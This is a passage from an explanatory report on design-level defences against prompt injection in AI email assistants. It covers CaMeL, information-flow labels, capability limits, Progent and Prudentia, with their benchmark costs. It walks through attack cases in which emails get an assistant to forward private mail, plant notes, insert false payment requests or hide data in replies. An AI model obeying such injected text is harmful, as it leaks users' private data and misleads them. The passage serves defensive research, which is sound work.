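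Several of these designs separate planning from reading. Suppose Anna, an employee, tells the mail assistant to send today's schedule to Ben. A planning model receives only her request and writes a plan: read today's calendar, turn it into a message, and send the message to Ben. An ordinary program carries out the plan, calling a second model, which has no tools, to write the message. If a stranger's calendar invitation contains an instruction to forward Anna's mail, the second model might follow it, but it can only write text. The program sends that text only to Ben, though the stranger can still change what it says.

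The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its planning model writes the plan as a short program. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, a technique called information-flow control.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that such tracking gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it came from a trusted source and one for who may read it. Anything a model writes takes the strictest labels of everything the model read. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Anna, Ben and Dan may read another, only Anna and Ben may read a summary of both.

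A program outside the model checks the labels before each action. It lets the assistant send a message if the decision to send came from a trusted source, such as Anna's own request, or if every recipient is already allowed to read the contents. In the forwarding attack, the decision came from a stranger's email and the stranger isn't allowed to read Anna's mail, so the program blocks the message. But the rule about readers only prevents leaks. If the stranger sends the malicious email to both Anna and Ben, both are allowed to read it, so the assistant could still send the stranger's words to Ben from Anna's account.

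A simpler approach, which needs no labels, is to limit which capabilities an agent combines. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta", because an injection can then steal data. Meta's "Rule of two" lets an agent have at most two of the three in one session unless a person approves its actions. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, called both ideas helpful but incomplete and said that researchers had already made attacks work with only two of the three. An injection that makes the model write a false summary, for example, needs no outside communication.

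Dongol proved that one form of this restriction prevents leaks through injected tool calls, whichever instructions the model obeys. The application permanently removes every tool an injection could use when the agent first reads untrusted text. The theorem covers agents with a plan fixed in advance, and assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the attacker can't see message timing. It doesn't cover harmful actions that leak nothing.

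If the assistant still has the sending tool after reading the stranger's email and then some private mail, an injected call can go out before the tool is removed. The operator can restore the tool only in a new conversation, because the old one still contains the stranger's email.

Dongol counts information as leaked only if an attacker couldn't have got it by using the product normally. Suppose an operator lets an assistant send an employee's free times to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who gets those times through an injected email learns nothing they couldn't have learned by asking, so patching against the injection would achieve little. To protect the free times, the operator would have to reconsider the feature.

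### The cost in completed tasks

These designs make agents less useful, though how much less depends on the tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark while under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without defences, and blocked every attack of the kind it was designed to stop. It also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

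AgentDojo suits systems that plan in advance, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing what a tool returns, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that all require such changes and also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's checkout page asking the user to log in first. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks. Li and colleagues chose the tasks to be hard for systems that plan in advance, so a real product's losses would probably fall somewhere between the two results.

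Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case, because the planning model must write the whole plan without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had it write alternatives for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner. The plans averaged about 40 branches, against 4 for AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest unrestricted models. An attacker couldn't add a step to a plan but could still influence which branch the agent took. For instance, a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement could make the agent click through to the attacker's site.

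A less radical system, Progent, checks each tool call against a list of permissions and doesn't require a fixed plan. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company that builds similar tools, tested it with a small open model. Progent made successful attacks much rarer but didn't eliminate them. Under attack, the agent completed 27% of its tasks with Progent and 45% without it, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls. Progent also uses a language model to write and update its permissions, which an attacker can still target.

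Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, object to how earlier studies measured the drawbacks of information-flow control. Those studies found that it cut completed tasks by up to 30%, but they compared it with agents that could act without asking anyone. Many real products already ask the user before an agent does anything important, so the researchers counted how often each agent needed a person's approval on AgentDojo. The table gives the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

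| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 48 | 24% |
| Tracks labels and asks only if a rule would block the action | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES, which also hides outside text from the planning model | 19 | 50% |
| Prudentia, which also tells the planning model the rules | about 17 | 59% |

By this measure, containment makes agents more independent. Fewer approval requests also improve security, because people who see too many start approving them without reading.

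Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a source instead of an action. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten things to do, one approval covers all ten. But if the user approves an email that contains a hidden instruction, that instruction gets the same authority as the user's own request.

### What the mail assistant would still need to fix

Suppose the operator rebuilds the mail assistant so that, as soon as it reads any mail, it loses its sending tool, web access and ability to save notes for the rest of the conversation. The application displays the assistant's answers as plain text. The assistant can still draft replies, which a separate program sends once the employee approves them.

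That approval has to cover the exact recipient and text. If the employee approved only the use of the sending tool, an injected call could use up the approval first, and the stranger would get private data while the employee's reply never went out. Dongol proved that approving the exact message prevents this. An attacker who can time the replies might still learn whether a guess at the private data was right.

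| Attack by email | What limits it | Emergency fix needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the assistant to forward private mail | The assistant can't send anything | No, whatever the wording |
| Puts private text in an image address | The application loads no images | No |
| Plants a note for later conversations | The assistant can't save notes | No |
| Adds a false payment request to a summary | Nothing | Yes |
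| Changes a reply that the employee asked for | The employee may notice | Yes |
| Exploits a bug in the code that sets these limits | Nothing | Yes, an ordinary patch |

In the first three rows, the operator doesn't have to reword the prompt or rush out a filter rule overnight. A new wording of the forwarding attack is still worth reviewing because it may also distort summaries, but the review can wait until morning.

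Email replies remain a problem because the attacker may be the person who receives them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email whose hidden instruction makes the assistant search for sensitive information and write it into the reply in invisible characters. Even an employee who reads the draft carefully would approve it. Code can strip out invisible characters, but a model could also hide information in its choice of words. Keeping other mail away from the model that writes the reply is safer but makes replies less helpful.

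The limits also depend on the application knowing which text came from outside. If an employee copies a paragraph from a web page into the chat, the assistant will treat it as the employee's own request. Narisetty and colleagues expect many failures in practice to come from text mislabeled in this way.

Researchers disagree about how much employees would miss the old assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that the steps an email assistant takes should very rarely depend on what a stranger has written, so most uses would still work. Narisetty and colleagues describe a common request that wouldn't work, which is to read an email and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. The operator could settle this for its own product by counting such requests in its logs. If they are rare, asking the employee to confirm each one would add little work.

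The bug in the last row of the table is the easiest to deal with because it is an ordinary software flaw, the kind NVIDIA thinks a CVE record should describe.

The false payment request is the hardest attack to prevent, because the assistant's job is to tell employees what strangers have written. The operator has to rely on prompt wording, filters and better models, which only make the attack less likely to work. The operator could also leave payment details out of summaries and have the assistant point to the original email, where the employee can at least see who is asking for the money.
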